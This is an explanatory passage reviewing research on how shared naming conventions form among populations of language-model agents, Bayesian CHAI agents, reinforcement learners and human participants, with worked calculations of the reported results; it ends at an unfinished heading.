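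### Language models play the game

In *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations* (2024; published in Science Advances in 2025), Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli had language models play a version of the game. Each population consisted of copies of one model: Llama 2, Llama 3, Llama 3.1 (all with 70 billion parameters) or Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The standard population had 24 agents, and the program drew a random pair for each exchange.

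Unlike the minimal game, this game has no speaker or hearer. Both agents choose a name at the same time from a list of ten letters, which the program shuffles for each agent. If they choose the same letter, each gains 100 points, and otherwise each loses 50. The prompt includes the agent's last five exchanges, with both players' choices and points, and an instruction to maximise its own score. It doesn't mention a population.

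Populations of every model agreed on a shared letter, and all except those of Llama 2 had done so by round 15. If a round has as many exchanges as there are agents, as in the team's later work, 15 rounds is about 30 exchanges per agent. Populations of up to 200 agents also agreed, as did populations with 26 letters to choose from.

Larger populations needed about as many rounds as smaller ones. In the minimal naming game, 200 agents would need nearly three times as many rounds as 24. The difference probably arises because the study's agents can't invent words and forget everything older than five exchanges, so their lexicons can't grow with the population. For the same reason, we can't learn from the study whether changing partners enlarges the vocabularies of language models.

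### How a preference arises

Some letters won much more often than others, though equally good letters should have won equally often. The favourites differed between models. This is partly because individual agents already prefer some letters. When agents could choose from the whole alphabet, populations always settled on "A", which individual agents strongly preferred from the start.

But populations also developed preferences when single agents showed none. Flint Ashery and colleagues tested this with two letters, Q and M. A Llama 3.1 agent with an empty memory chose M in 50.8% of 10,000 trials, which isn't statistically distinguishable from an even split. Populations of these agents still favoured M.

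Flint Ashery and colleagues published the probabilities behind the first few choices, so we can work out what two Llama 3.1 agents would do in a fixed pair, a case the study didn't include. They have a 50% chance of matching in the first exchange. Suppose they miss, with agent 1 choosing Q and agent 2 choosing M. Each then tends to switch to its partner's letter, agent 1 with probability 0.951 and agent 2 with probability 0.995, so about 95% of the time they swap letters and miss again.

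In the third exchange, agent 1 chooses M with a probability of 0.549 and agent 2 with a probability of 0.848:

both choose M: 0.549 × 0.848 = 0.466
both choose Q: 0.451 × 0.152 = 0.069

The two agents match 53% of the time, and 87% of those matches are on M. The model favors M even though the two agents' experiences are identical except that Q and M are swapped. Among all pairs that have matched by the third exchange, including those that matched earlier, about 62% first matched on M. The preference therefore begins as soon as two agents react to each other, even without a community.

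The example also shows a benefit of separate speaker and hearer roles. In the minimal naming game, a failed first exchange leaves both agents with the speaker's word, so a fixed pair always succeeds in the second. If both agents choose a word at the same time and each then switches to the other's, they can keep failing to match.

Some of these conventions were easy to overturn. Flint Ashery and colleagues added agents that always used the losing letter and measured how many it took to convert the rest. The share of the population needed ranged from 2% to 67%, depending on the model and the letter already adopted. Llama 3.1 populations that started on the weaker letter abandoned it without any such agents. Language models can therefore abandon a convention even when they all share it.

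### Have the models read about it?

*Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage* (Barrie and Törnberg, 2025) raises two objections. The first is that the agents' eventual agreement is trivial, because the simulation code cuts an agent's vocabulary down to the last matched word, which makes further matches on that word more likely. The second is that the models' training data may have included descriptions of such games, and the models may be reproducing the known result. Barrie and Törnberg described the game to 14 models, ten times each. Most identified it as a coordination game and recommended repeating a choice that has worked.

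Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025), in *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"*, answer that cutting down the vocabulary is a standard part of the naming game. They also asked the models whether they were facing one player or a whole population, and every model tested answered "one player" every time. An agent that believes this and sticks with its first successful letter is following a good strategy for a fixed pair. In a population, the same strategy would hinder agreement, because different pairs start with different letters and some agents have to switch.

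The reply answers the second objection well. A model may have learned that players should coordinate, but that knowledge isn't enough to predict which letter 24 agents will choose or to explain why populations of different models favour different letters. Prior knowledge may still help the agents coordinate faster.

Later work gives a better answer to the first objection. Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2025), in *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, recorded how likely a model was to choose each of two words for each of the 1,365 possible memories of up to five exchanges. They then used these probabilities to simulate populations without calling the model each time. Nearly all the populations still agreed on a word, even though these agents only drop the oldest exchange from memory and never cut their vocabulary down to a winning word.

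### Groups from two agents to thousands

Flint and colleagues used this method to vary the size of the group. They tested GPT-4o, Llama 3.1, Phi-4 and QwQ-32B on eleven pairs of words. As groups grew, one word won more often, until in most cases the result was certain. The group size needed for this varied greatly, and for one word pair and model it was around 10,000 agents.

The smallest group had two agents, which makes it a fixed pair. This is the nearest thing to a fixed-pair condition in this line of work, although Flint and colleagues were studying group size and didn't compare many fixed pairs with a community of changing partners. With the words "short" and "tall", two Llama agents always settled on the same word of the two. If we picked two agents from different pairs, they would therefore understand each other without any shared history. In general, if a share *x* of pairs settles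 on one word and the rest on the other, strangers from different pairs agree with probability

*x*² + (1 − *x*)²

When the preferred word is chosen 62% of the time, as with the Llama pairs above, two strangers agree only 53% of the time. At 90% they agree 82% of the time, and at 100% they always agree. Strangers can therefore pass the test because they share a preference, whereas in the naming game agents have to spread a word through the population. A shared preference also makes the result less of a convention, since a word that copies of one model always choose could hardly have been different.

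Pairs and larger communities of agents running the same model can favour opposite words. A single Llama agent choosing between "straight" and "gay" preferred "straight", but groups of six or more tended to settle on "gay". Smaller groups did not show this reversal.

*Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (2026) adds newer runs with 24 agents. One model, Qwen2.5-7B, reached agreement in only two of three runs. The populations that agreed did so 2 to 28 times as fast as the minimal naming game, which needed a median of 2,076 exchanges. That comparison may overstate the models' advantage. If we scale down the figure for 10,000 agents, the minimal game should take 24 agents only about 150 exchanges, so the benchmark may use a stricter test of agreement or a different version of the game.

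### Language models with three neighbours

In the experiments described so far, any agent could meet any other. In *Exploring the Topology and Memory of Consensus*, Mehdizadeh and Hilbert (2026) gave each of 16 agents three permanent neighbours. The agents, copies of Gemini 2.0 Flash, chose among ten letters for the same rewards as before. Mehdizadeh and Hilbert compared eight networks and memory lengths of 2, 5 and 10 exchanges in 432 runs of 1,600 exchanges each, so each pair of neighbours had about 67 exchanges per run.

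Four of the networks had short paths between agents and little clustering. The other four had longer paths or tight local clusters. The table shows how often neighbours matched in the last 50 exchanges.

| Exchanges remembered | Short paths, little clustering | Longer paths or tight clusters |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 99.6% | 94.2% |
| 5 | 91.5% | 90.6% |
| 10 | 85.2% | 89.1% |

A longer memory made agents less successful, as it did for Barr's Stay–Switch learners, and left more letters in use at the end. The agents' choices fitted a simple rule in which an agent picks the letter its recent partners have chosen most often. Under this rule, an agent that remembers ten exchanges still counts letters that its neighbours have since given up.

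More letters survived in the networks with longer paths or tight clusters, even though neighbours there matched about as often overall as in the other networks. As on a grid, neighbours formed groups that agreed among themselves, but groups further apart kept different letters. With a memory of ten, these networks settled into this divided state after about 190 exchanges, while the others took 615 to settle. Agents that linked different groups matched their neighbours less often than other agents did.

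Sixteen agents form 120 possible pairs, but Mehdizadeh and Hilbert tested only the 24 pairs of neighbours. Where several letters survived, some of the other 96 pairs would have failed to match, but the high success rates cover only neighbours. They also had no fixed-pair condition, since every agent had three partners.

The choices don't seem specific to Gemini. Given the same 240 histories, Claude Haiku 4.5 matched its choice 95.4% of the time and GPT-4o-mini 94.2%. *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations* (2026) uses the probabilities that Flint and colleagues recorded to study much longer games on networks, with runs of up to 100,000 rounds.

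### Communities whose members come and go

All these populations have a fixed membership, so their agents can become more alike only by changing what they say. In an open community, agents can also join and leave. Suppose four members say "ba" for rain and four say "ku". Of the 28 possible pairs, 12 agree, so conventionality is 0.43. If two members who say "ku" leave and two newcomers who say "ba" replace them, 16 pairs agree and conventionality rises to 0.57, although no agent has learned a new word.

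Li, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Attraction, Not Adaptation*, found signs of such a process on Moltbook, a discussion site for AI agents. They analysed about 377,000 posts by 46,000 agents in 42 of its forums over 18 weeks. They used a language model to turn each post into numbers that represent its meaning, then measured how similar the posts in each forum were each week.

Posts became significantly more alike in 12 forums and significantly less alike in 8. On average, posts within a forum grew more alike, while posts across the site as a whole grew less alike. The forums' vocabularies also diverged, with a standard measure of the difference between two forums' word frequencies rising from 0.39 to 0.52.

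Li and colleagues then looked only at agents that had been active for at least 10 of the 18 weeks. If agents were adapting to their forum, these long-standing members should have grown more alike. In most forums they didn't, and they didn't converge significantly in any of the forums that converged overall. Newcomers' first posts, however, were already more similar to their own forum's average (0.47) than to that of another forum chosen at random (0.34). Agents whose posts were closer to the forum's average also stayed slightly longer (3.69 weeks against 3.40) and posted more often.

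The evidence against adaptation is stronger than the evidence that agents seek out forums that suit their language. An agent that posts in a cybersecurity forum will probably write about cybersecurity, and this alone would make its first post resemble the others there. Li and colleagues tested this explanation using the agents' profile descriptions, which accounted for only 5.6% of the variation. But a profile may be a poor guide to the topic of a particular post, and the researchers couldn't see the agents' full instructions.

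The lack of adaptation is also less surprising than it would be in people. Moltbook's agents don't seem to have a lasting memory of their own past, and they write each post from their instructions and the current discussion. Without such memory, an agent can't store a partner's word and use it with the next partner, as agents in the naming game do.

Agents can write similar posts without sharing conventions. They can write about the same things in different words, or use the same word with different meanings. The study shows that a community can become more uniform because its membership changes, but it doesn't measure whether its members understand each other better.

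## Bayesian agents that learn about each partner and about the community

An agent in the naming game has one lexicon for everyone, so a word it drops to suit a new partner is also gone when the old partner returns. People seem to keep separate words for different partners. *The Role of Metarepresentation in the Production and Resolution of Referring Expressions* (Horton and Brennan, 2016) describes an experiment by Stellmann and Brennan in which groups of four people worked in pairs. One partner described tangrams, which are abstract geometric figures, and the other had to find the matching cards. In one group, A and B ended up calling a figure "the bell bottomed jumper", while C and D called the same figure "the anchor".

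After four rounds, they changed partners. With D, A replaced the short name with a long, hesitant description of someone who might be jumping in bell bottoms, or might be a candle. A and D eventually agreed on "anchor", while B and C took 27 turns to settle on something like "bell-bottom anchor". Four rounds later, the original pairs reunited. A and B immediately went back to their bell-bottoms name, and C and D to their anchor name.

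The four agents with "ba" and "ku" changed partners in the same way, and those that kept every mapping then understood their old partners only half the time, because they had no record of which partner used which code. *From partners to populations* (Hawkins, Franke and colleagues, 2021) describes agents that keep such a record. Its model, CHAI (Continual Hierarchical Adaptation through Inference), gives each agent beliefs on two levels: what each partner means by a form, and what people in the community generally mean by it.

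### Two levels of belief

In the model's formulas, φ (phi) is the lexicon of one partner and Θ (theta) describes the community, including how common each meaning of a form is. An agent can't observe either, so it gives every possibility a probability and updates these probabilities with Bayes' rule:

P(φ, Θ | data) ∝ P(data | φ) × P(φ | Θ) × P(Θ)

The sign ∝ means "is proportional to". On the right, P(Θ) is how plausible the agent found a certain kind of community before any data. P(φ | Θ) is how likely a member of such a community is to have the lexicon φ. P(data | φ) is how well that lexicon predicts what this partner has said and done. The agent therefore finds a lexicon believable if it fits the partner's behaviour, is common in the community, or both. The agent relies on the community at first and shifts towards the partner's own behaviour as it gathers more evidence about them.

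The agent also learns about the community from all its partners together:

P(Θ | all data) = sum of P(φ₁, φ₂, …, Θ | all data) over all possible lexicons of its partners

For any given view of the community, the agent adds up the support from every combination of lexicons its partners might have. The result is what the agent expects of the next stranger.

The agents learn from full feedback, since both find out after each exchange which object the speaker meant and which one the hearer chose. They also assume that partners choose their words helpfully. If a partner says "ku" for sun, the agent infers that "ba" probably doesn't mean sun to that partner, who might otherwise have said "ba". Hawkins and colleagues point out that this inference has much the same effect as the rule in simpler models that weakens competing mappings after a success.

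### One change of partner in numbers

Hawkins and colleagues compare three kinds of agent. The first has a single belief about what forms mean and applies it to everyone (complete pooling). The second has a separate belief for each partner and starts from scratch with every new one (no pooling). The third, the CHAI agent, has beliefs about each partner and about the community as a whole (partial pooling).

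A made-up example shows how they differ. An agent wants to know whether its partner uses "ba" to mean rain or sun. Suppose each exchange multiplies the odds in favour of the partner's true meaning by 9. After four exchanges with a partner who means rain, the odds in favour of rain are 9⁴ to 1, or 6,561 to 1.

The CHAI agent also needs a starting belief about the community. Suppose it considers every possible share of people who mean rain by "ba", from none to all, equally likely. Once it is practically sure about its earlier partners, the chance that the next one means rain is

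(1 + number of earlier partners who meant rain) / (2 + number of earlier partners)

After one partner who meant rain, this is 2/3. The second partner in the example means sun. The table shows how strongly each agent believes that its current partner means rain.

| Stage | One belief for everyone | Separate beliefs | Two levels |
|---|---|---|---|
| First partner, before any exchange | 50% | 50% | 50% |
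| First partner, after four exchanges | 99.98% | 99.98% | 99.98% |
| Second partner, before any exchange | 99.98% | 50% | 67% |
| Second partner, after one exchange | 99.86% | 10% | 18% |
| Second partner, after four exchanges | 50% | 0.02% | 0.03% |
| First partner again | 50% | 99.98% | 99.97% |

The agent with one belief needs four exchanges with the second partner just to become undecided, and by then it is also undecided about the first partner. The other two agents adapt after a single exchange and still remember what the first partner means, as A and B did.

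If the second partner had also meant rain, the CHAI agent would have expected a third to mean rain with a probability of 75%. If the third had too, the probability for a fourth would have been 80%. The agent with separate beliefs would have stayed at 50%. These probabilities depend on the number of partners, not the number of exchanges, so an agent in a fixed pair would be only 67% sure about a stranger, however many times it talked to its partner. An agent with rotating partners can learn much more about the community from far fewer exchanges.

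### Why messages get shorter

People who describe the same figure repeatedly to the same partner use fewer and fewer words. In CHAI, this happens because speakers weigh the chance of a misunderstanding against the effort of speaking. They give each possible message a score:

score = (1 − *w*) × average of ln(chance that the hearer picks the right object) − *w* × number of words

The average is over the lexicons the hearer might have, and *w* is the weight of effort (0.24 in the simulations). Agents usually choose the message with the highest score, but not always.

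Suppose a speaker is 55% sure that the hearer links "ba" to rain, and equally sure about "mi". If the speaker says only "ba", the hearer has a 45% chance of thinking of sun. If it says "ba mi", the chance that the hearer takes both words to mean sun is 20%. In another 50% of cases the two words contradict each other and the hearer has to guess, which is better than being misled. If a misled hearer still picks the right object by accident 0.5% of the time, "ba" scores −2.05 and "ba mi" scores −1.56, so the longer message is better. Once the speaker is 99% sure of each word, "ba" scores higher, at −0.28 compared with −0.49 for "ba mi".

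Hawkins and colleagues simulated 1,000 fixed pairs with two objects and four words. The average message shrank from about 1.5 words to about 1. In a simpler version with two words and only one-word messages, accuracy started at chance and rose as the pairs settled on a code. Agents that gave old evidence as much weight as new evidence levelled off below perfect accuracy, so forgetting helps Bayesian agents too. Early misunderstandings leave the two partners with conflicting evidence, which does less harm as they forget it.

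### Networks of four agents

To study changes of partner, Hawkins and colleagues put four agents in a network and paired each with the other three in turn. Each pairing lasted eight exchanges, so each agent took part in 24. The agents again had two objects and four words, and partners took turns speaking. Each kind of agent played in 48 networks.

Agents with one shared belief about all partners didn't lengthen their messages when they met someone new, while agents with a separate belief about each partner returned to roughly their original length each time. CHAI agents also used longer messages after the first change of partner, because the first partner's wording might have been a personal quirk. After several partners, they became more likely to start with a short message.

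Hawkins and colleagues also measured agreement, counting two agents as agreeing on an object if their messages for it shared at least one word. Among agents with one belief about all partners, agreement between current partners fell from 99% to 85% as habits from the first partnership carried over into the next. Among agents with a separate belief about each partner, agreement between agents who weren't currently paired stayed near chance. CHAI agents increasingly agreed with agents outside their current pair, while agreement with their current partner stayed high.

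These results could depend on the chosen settings, so Hawkins and colleagues varied four of them, including the weight given to effort and the rate of forgetting. Only CHAI consistently produced both a jump in message length after a change of partner and shorter opening messages over time.

The reported measures don't include the networks' accuracy. After a change of partner, we would expect accuracy to fall most among agents that hold one belief about everyone, because they start the new partnership confident and often wrong. The measure of agreement doesn't test how well strangers agree, either. In a network of four, an agent with its third partner has met everyone, so the agents outside its pair are all former partners.

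### The experiment with people

Hawkins and colleagues then tested 92 people in 23 groups of four. Participants described four tangrams to each other in a chat window, with 16 exchanges per partner. They swapped roles after every four exchanges. After each exchange they learned whether the choice was right, and they received a bonus for correct choices. A coloured avatar showed them who their partner was.

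Descriptions became about 17% shorter with each repetition to the same partner. When people changed partners, their descriptions grew by about half, but their first descriptions with each new partner were about 18% shorter than with the previous partner. Hawkins and colleagues report these effects on a logarithmic scale (−0.19, 0.43 and −0.20), and all three were statistically significant.

| | One belief for everyone | Separate beliefs | Two levels | People |
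|---|---|---|---|---|
| Messages lengthen after a change of partner | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| First messages get shorter from partner to partner | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Agreement outside the current pair | Rises | Near chance | Rises | Rises |
| Agreement between current partners after the first change | Falls | No fall predicted | No fall | No clear fall (p = 0.51) |

The last row is weaker evidence than the others. Descriptions get longer after a change of partner, and two long descriptions are more likely to share a word than two short ones, which could hide a fall in agreement. But Hawkins and colleagues got similar results with stricter measures of similarity.

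Practice could also explain the second row. People might start afresh with every partner but get better at describing tangrams, so that their first descriptions get shorter anyway. Hawkins and colleagues accept that the lengths alone can't rule this out. Their best evidence against it is that members of each group converged on similar descriptions that differed from those of other groups, which practice alone wouldn't explain.

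### Describing for insiders and outsiders

*Respect the code* (Hawkins, Liu and colleagues, 2021) reports a follow-up experiment that gives another way to separate practice from learning about the community. The paper adds a third level to the model, so that partners belong to groups and groups belong to the wider population. What an agent learns from members of the red team should then affect its expectations of other red players more than its expectations of blue players.

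They had 132 people in 33 groups of four play nearly the same game. The first descriptions averaged 9.4 words for the first partner, 8.3 for the second and 7.3 for the third. Afterwards, participants wrote descriptions that averaged 8.0 words for a future member of their own team and 8.9 for a future member of the other team.

Practice should help equally with both audiences, so it doesn't explain the difference. People seem to have treated some of their shorter names as belonging to their team, even though only arbitrary colours distinguished the teams. But the difference was less than a word, and descriptions for their own team were longer than the model predicted. Hawkins and colleagues suggest that participants may have doubted that a hypothetical newcomer would know the team's names.

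They also showed the descriptions to 500 people who hadn't played. These outsiders did slightly better with descriptions meant for the other team, but only when the writer had produced those descriptions first. This is weak evidence that the longer descriptions were also clearer.

*Respect the code* and the first experiment both tested transfer to new people. *Ad hoc conventions generalize to new referents* (2025) reports a similar transfer to new objects. Partners' descriptions also became more similar for figures they hadn't discussed.

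### How partner-specific learning can help a community

In CHAI, agents can adapt to each partner and still form a common code. Learning about each partner separately helps them work out what partners have in common, because one unusual partner can't distort their view of everyone else.

Suppose an agent has had 20 exchanges with a partner who uses "ba" to mean sun, and two exchanges with each of three partners who use it to mean rain. An agent that pools all its evidence has 20 exchanges for sun and 6 for rain, so it would expect a stranger to mean sun. A CHAI agent counts partners, and three of its four mean rain. By the formula above, it expects a stranger to mean rain with a probability of about 4/6, or 67%. It can still use "ba" for sun with the first partner.

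This could help in the workbench, where agents had about 200 exchanges with each partner and carried the resulting habits into the next partnership. A CHAI agent would have much less to unlearn, because it would treat those exchanges as good evidence about one partner but weak evidence about the other eight agents.

But communities can agree without partner-specific learning. In the simulations, agents that used one belief for all partners also increasingly agreed across the network, and Barr's 10,000 reinforcement learners converged without distinguishing between partners. CHAI's advantage in these simulations is that the community's convention forms without reducing agreement between current partners. It is unclear whether this advantage holds in larger communities, because the networks in these simulations had only four members.

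Adapting to partners can remove the need for a convention. *Cultural Evolution Drives the Emergence of Conventions in Neural Emergent Communication* (2026) describes populations of neural networks in which listeners learned each speaker's language and succeeded without a shared one. Half of those agents only spoke and the other half only listened. CHAI agents alternate roles, so they also have to choose words for strangers, and a belief about the community helps them do this.

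### What the model takes for granted

CHAI agents need to recognise their partners, unlike Barr's agents and those in the naming game. In many human conversations it is reasonable to assume that speakers can do this, but they don't always use the information. *Modeling Human-Like Color Naming Behavior in Context* (2026) cites research by Ostrand and Ferreira in which speakers relied on general patterns across all their partners when telling them apart brought no advantage.

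The model also requires a lot of computation. If every word refers to one object, two objects and four words allow 2⁴, or 16, possible lexicons for one partner and 4,096 combinations for three partners. Eight objects and 16 words allow about 281 trillion lexicons for one partner. Hawkins and colleagues had to estimate the probabilities in their network simulations from random samples, and they say exact inference isn't feasible at the scale of a real language. They present CHAI as an account of the problem people solve, and leave open how the brain solves it.

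Agents simpler than CHAI's can form conventions. Spike and colleagues found that how agents represent their mappings internally makes little difference, as long as they can link meanings to signals. Their agents also didn't generally need to know how a hearer interpreted a signal, whereas CHAI's speakers use this information to work out the hearer's lexicon. Because conventions can form without CHAI, the case for it depends on whether it explains details of human behaviour that simpler models miss.

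One simpler explanation is priming, in which hearing a word makes a person more likely to use it. This explains why partners come to use the same words, but not why their descriptions get shorter. Speakers shorten their descriptions even when the listener can't speak and the speakers learn only that the listener's choices are correct. If they learn that the listener keeps making mistakes, their descriptions stay long. Priming also doesn't easily explain why A didn't repeat "the bell bottomed jumper" to D, since that was what A had last heard B call the figure.

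Horton and Brennan propose a mechanism between priming and full reasoning about another person's mind. They suggest that people remember their partner's identity along with the words and the object, and that meeting this partner again brings the words back to mind. The partner could be one more cue in the memory formula that Reitter and Lebiere used. This would explain why A and B returned to their old name at once, without any calculation of probabilities.

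The memory account explains less well why people open with shorter descriptions for their third partner than for their second, since a new partner doesn't cue any memories. It would need an extra process that gradually turns words shared by several partners into general expectations. Hawkins and colleagues suggest that people might use such a process to carry out the inference that CHAI describes. The two accounts may therefore be compatible, and the experiments so far can't distinguish between them.

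### Language models and their partners

Language models can succeed at the same kind of task without learning much about their partner. In *Aligned but Not Partner-Specific*, Wang, Mishra and colleagues (2026) had 45 pairs of GPT-5 agents describe tangrams to each other and compared them with recordings of 42 human pairs. The agents could refer back to their earlier exchanges, including the images. The agents identified the right tangram in 95.0% of rounds, compared with 99.8% for people.

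Late in the game, people used about 30% as many content words per round as at the start, while the agents still used about 90% as many. To test whether shared wording depended on shared history, Wang and colleagues created artificial pairs by combining rounds from two different pairs that had described the same figure at a similar stage. Among people, about one in five turns in real pairs contained wording that both partners used, but such overlap was rare in artificial pairs. Among the agents, about 98% of turns contained shared wording in both real and artificial pairs.

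Agents from different pairs would therefore probably understand each other well without a convention having spread between them, because they run on the same model and describe the figures the same way from the start, much like the pairs of Llama agents that always chose the same word.

The test may have missed some partner-specific learning. The agents' turns were about eight times as long as people's, so almost any two turns would have shared some wording. Each figure also came up only 1.72 times per session on average, compared with 3.93 for people. Because the agents had no incentive to be brief (in CHAI's terms, effort had no weight), knowing a partner well would have given them no reason to shorten their messages, although they could still have adopted the partner's wording.

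## Two agents that coordinate without sharing meanings

The GPT-5 agents used the same wording without having developed it together. By contrast, Kondylidis, Yaman and colleagues (2025) found in *Successful Misunderstandings* that pairs of agents can develop a code together and succeed with it every time, even though the two partners use the same signals for opposite things.

Researchers often treat success as evidence that agents share meanings. Two members of the team had done so a few months earlier in *A framework for establishing shared, task-oriented understanding in hybrid open multi-agent systems* (2025). That paper distinguishes between agents that can do a task together and agents that have similar concepts, but uses the first as an indirect measure of the second. It does so because nobody can observe a person's concepts directly, and the inner workings of a neural network are hard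 to interpret.

### Agents in separate rooms

The game is a version of Lewis's signalling game in which the two players are in separate rooms. The speaker's room is in one of two states, red or green, and the hearer can open or close a switch. One action is right for red and the other for green, but neither agent knows which. Both agents get a reward of 1 if the hearer picks the right action and −1 otherwise. The speaker never sees the action and the hearer never sees the state, so they share only the signal and the reward.

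Each agent keeps two separate sets of running totals, one for speaking and one for hearing:

1. As a speaker, it has a total for each signal in each state. It considers only signals that have earned more in the current state than in the other one, and prefers those with the highest totals. If there are none, it invents a signal.
2. As a hearer, it has a total for each signal and each action, and prefers the action with the higher total. With totals of 3 and 1, it picks the first action 88% of the time.
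3. After the exchange, the speaker adds the reward to its total for that signal and state, and the hearer adds it to its total for that signal and action.

Agents also forget signals they haven't used in their last 20 exchanges. At first, up to 20% of their choices are random, but this share falls to zero over the first 5,000 exchanges.

Suppose agent 1 sees red and says "ba", agent 2 happens to open the switch, and both get a reward of 1. Agent 1 has learned something about saying "ba" when it sees red, and agent 2 has learned something about opening the switch when it hears "ba". But agent 1 doesn't know that "ba" made its partner open a switch, and agent 2 doesn't know that "ba" had to do with red. Neither has learned anything about using "ba" in the other's role.

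### Opposite codes

If opening is right for red and closing is right for green, two agents can therefore end up like this:

| | Says in red | Says in green | On hearing "ba" | On hearing "ku" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 | ba | ku | Closes | Opens |
| Agent 2 | ku | ba | Opens | Closes |

When agent 1 sees red, it says "ba" and agent 2 opens the switch. When agent 2 sees red, it says "ku" and agent 1 opens the switch. They also communicate green correctly in both directions, so the pair never fails. But if agent 1 talked to a copy of itself, it would say "ba" for red, the copy would close the switch, and every exchange would go wrong.

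Messages in each direction between the two agents can use either of two codes, so a pair has four perfect arrangements. In two of them, both directions use the same code, and in the other two they use opposite codes. The rewards don't favour any of the four, so we expect about half of all pairs to end up with opposite codes.

Kondylidis and colleagues detect such cases with a measure they call "intent met". It is the share of exchanges in which the speaker, on hearing its own signal, would have taken the same action as the hearer did. If the exchange succeeds but the speaker would have acted differently, they call it a successful misunderstanding. (Their published shares for the two measures always add up to 100%, even where many exchanges fail, so the second seems to include some unsuccessful exchanges.)

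"Misunderstanding" is a debatable name for this, because agent 2 responds to "ba" exactly as agent 1 needs it to. The agents understand each other perfectly in the sense that the listener recovers what the speaker meant, but they lack a shared convention. They are like a grandmother who speaks Spanish and a grandchild who answers in English, each following the other.

The difference between coordinating and sharing meanings matters once an agent assumes that its partner uses words as it does. Agent 1 says "ba" when it sees red, and it earns rewards by closing the switch when it hears "ba". If it assumes that its partner also says "ba" for red, it will wrongly conclude that closing is the right action for red. If it then has to act alone in a red room, it will close the switch and fail.

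### Two, three and four agents

Kondylidis and colleagues ran three experiments, each 1,000 times. Agents had 10,000 exchanges to settle on a code in the first phase, and another 10,000 with at least one new partner in the second.

The first experiment began with a fixed pair, which a newcomer later joined. The second began with three agents that all talked to each other, and a newcomer joined them later. In the third, agents 1 and 2 could talk to agent 3 but not to each other until the second phase. Kondylidis and colleagues also repeated the third experiment with four agents in two groups of two, where agents at first talked only to members of the other group. The table shows the averages at the end of each phase. "Signals" is the number of distinct forms an agent knows.

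| Arrangement | Reward, phase 1 | Signals, phase 1 | Intent met, phase 1 | Reward, phase 2 | Signals, phase 2 | Intent met, phase 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two agents, then a newcomer | 1.00 | 2.03 | 49% | 0.80 | 2.75 | 70% |
| Three mutual partners, then a newcomer | 0.99 | 2.12 | 98% | 0.99 | 2.08 | 99% |
| Three agents, one pairing forbidden at first | 0.99 | 2.48 | 50% | 0.71 | 2.24 | 69% |
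| Two groups of two, then mixed | Maximum | About 2 | About half | 0.68 | 2.54 | 68% |

After the first phase, the four arrangements look the same if judged only by reward. The pairs' average of 49% hides a split in which nearly every pair must have been close to either 0% or 100%, because the standard deviation was 0.49 and the largest possible for a share is about 0.50. Kondylidis and colleagues put about 40% of the pairs at each extreme, but the standard deviation suggests that the true figures were closer to half.

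Lexicons grew and then shrank, as in the naming game. After 100 exchanges, agents in pairs knew an average of 3.1 signals and agents with two mutual partners knew 4.9, but both groups ended with about two. Forbidding one pairing slowed the decline.

In the second phase, a correct action earns 1 and a wrong one loses 1, so random guessing averages 0. A reward of 0.80 therefore means that 90% of exchanges succeeded, and 0.71 means about 86%. Both figures are averages over runs that had a shared code and runs that didn't. Pairs with a shared code had no lasting trouble with the newcomer, while pairs with opposite codes didn't recover.

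### Why three mutual partners agree

Kondylidis and colleagues conclude from these results that agents can form shared meanings only if there are at least three of them and each can interact with every other. They don't derive these conditions, but we can explain them with a short argument.

If there are only two signals, each hearer interprets each signal in only one way, and all exchanges succeed, then two speakers who share a hearer must use the same signals. For example, if agent 3 opens the switch on hearing "ba", anyone who talks to agent 3 has to say "ba" for red.

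When three agents all talk to and understand one another, any two of them share a hearer. Agent 3 understands both agents 1 and 2, so those two use the same signals for the same meanings. Agent 1 likewise understands both agents 2 and 3, so all three use the same signals. Because each agent interprets the others correctly, it also interprets signals the way it uses them.

In a pair, each agent hears only the other. Agent 1's way of speaking has to fit agent 2's way of reading, and agent 2's way of speaking has to fit agent 1's way of reading, but the two directions are independent.

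Two groups can have the same problem. If agents 1 and 2 talk only to agents 3 and 4, the agents within each group must speak alike because they share the same hearers. But the two groups can still use opposite codes, so changing partners is not enough to produce a shared code. In the four-agent experiment, every agent had two partners, and about half of the runs still ended with opposite codes.

Larger groups wouldn't help. Two groups of 50 could still use opposite codes, even though more than half of all possible pairings in the population would be allowed. Kondylidis's doctoral thesis, *Establishing Task-oriented Understanding Between Agents*, gives the condition as "strongly interconnected" groups of at least three, which isn't quite right. The argument holds only if the population can't be divided into two camps whose members talk only to the opposite camp. Any loop with an odd number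 of agents rules out such a division, provided everyone is connected to it. Five agents in a ring would therefore have to agree, although each has only two partners, while four or ten in a ring would not.

So the second condition is stricter than it needs to be. Kondylidis and colleagues recognise this when they suggest using a "misunderstanding detection" team of three agents in larger populations. If the three succeed with each other in every state, they share a code, and any other agent that always succeeds with one of them shares it too. The argument supports this if its assumptions hold.

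### Why the agents stay stuck

The same reasoning predicts how badly the third experiment should go in its second phase. Suppose agents 1 and 2 say "ba" for red, while agent 3 says "ku". Agents 1 and 2 have learned from agent 3 to close the switch when they hear "ba". When they finally meet, agent 1 says "ba" for red and agent 2 closes the switch, so all their exchanges fail. If the program picks each of the three pairings equally often, a third of all exchanges fail, which gives an average reward of 0.33. Runs with a shared code earn 1. If half of the runs are of each kind, the overall average is

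(1 + 0.33) / 2 = 0.67

With two groups of two, two of the six pairings fail, so the prediction is the same. The observed rewards were 0.71 and 0.68, about what we would expect if the agents had learned almost nothing from 10,000 further exchanges.

The learning rule explains why. Agent 1 now hears "ba" about equally often from agent 2, when closing the switch fails, and from agent 3, when it works. Each failure subtracts 1 from the total and each success adds 1, so the total hardly changes. The agents have also stopped exploring. A different learning rule might do better, but it would face the same difficulty, because any change in how agent 1 reads "ba" would hurt its results with agent 3 as much as it helped with agent 2.

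When agent 1 says "ba" for red and agent 2 wrongly closes the switch, agent 1 would have closed it too. The "intent met" measure therefore counts the speaker's intent as met in these failures, even though both agents are penalized.

Pairs with a newcomer averaged 0.80, which is better than this calculation suggests. If a newcomer joins a pair with opposite codes and uses only their two signals, it can match only one agent's code, and the overall average should again be 0.67. These agents also knew more signals, so the newcomer may have brought in some that neither of the others already misread.

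### Hearers that know more than one word

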